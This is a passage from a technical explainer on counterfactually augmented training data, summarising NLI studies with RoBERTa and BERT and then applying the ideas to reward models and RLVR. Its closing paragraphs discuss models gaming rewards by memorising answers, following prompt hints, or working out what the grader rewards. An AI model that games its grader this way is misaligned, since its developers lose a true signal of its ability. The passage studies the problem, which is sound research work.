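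The benefit did not carry over to natural language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one version of RoBERTa on 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues, most of them edited, and another on 8,300 ordinary examples. The two versions did about equally well on MNLI, which covers more varied text, but the version trained on edits did worse on sentences with added negation. Edited examples repeat most of the original's words, and the edited set contained only about 70% as many different short phrases as the ordinary set.

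### Valid cues that nobody edited

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why edits can do harm. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza, and a worker changes "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking", which makes the sentence false. The word "two" now appears in both a true sentence and a false one, just as "horror" appeared with both verdicts, so the edit makes a valid cue look as uninformative as a shortcut. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number, so it may accept "three children are eating".

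In a simple linear model, Joshi and He calculate when this makes training on edits worse than using no edits at all. Let m be the share of the valid signal carried by the cues that workers edited. With equal noise in every cue, and a shortcut as strong as all the valid cues together, edits do harm if

m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

The edits would therefore be guaranteed to help only if workers changed cues carrying more than three-quarters of the signal. Real language models are not linear, so the exact figure matters less than the direction of the effect.

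Joshi and He found the same effect in RoBERTa. They trained it on 1,400 examples at a time, either ordinary examples or pairs with one type of edit, and tested it on several types of edit.

| Trained on | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

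Each type of edit improved results on its own kind of test and hurt them on the others shown. With the number of examples fixed, using more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI. Adding more edited examples without more variety soon stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary ones worked better.

Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Workers often made a sentence false by adding "not", so negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data. On MNLI sentences where negation is misleading, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edits, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary examples.

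McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training, and BERT then did very well on HANS as a whole. But when they left out pairs whose passive first sentence implies the second, and kept passive pairs without that implication, BERT got every example of the missing kind wrong. It had apparently replaced its old shortcut with a rule that passive sentences imply nothing.

Looser edits may avoid some of these problems. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. The rewrites improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than edits by people. This result fits Joshi and He's explanation, since a freer rewrite changes more valid cues at once, but it comes from the task on which edits had already worked best.

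### Edited data for reward models and RLVR

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* applies the idea to reward models by editing responses instead of questions. Its method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that make an answer good, then rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. Developers don't have to name the shortcuts in advance, but they do rely on the model's list. If the list omits a valid quality, Joshi and He's argument suggests that the reward model may learn to ignore that quality.

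In RLVR, a template can supply edited questions and their answers, but adding one edited version of each question may not be enough. In the earlier policy-gradient example, sound reasoning was right 90% of the time and memorised answers 95%, so memorised answers would still have the higher advantage on the original question. Rewarding the model only when it gets both versions right would still favour memorisation, because working out both answers succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, while reciting the first and working out the second succeeds 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time.

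Drawing new numbers each time the question comes up would remove the fixed answer that the model could memorise, but not a shortcut that works for all the numbers, such as following a hint in the prompt. Soubki and colleagues' experiment suggests that the hints would have to be wrong often to discourage that shortcut. Varied training also has a drawback if van der Weij and colleagues are right that it favours general strategies such as reward-seeking. Changing the numbers or the hints does not stop a model that works out what the grader rewards, because the grader stays the same.
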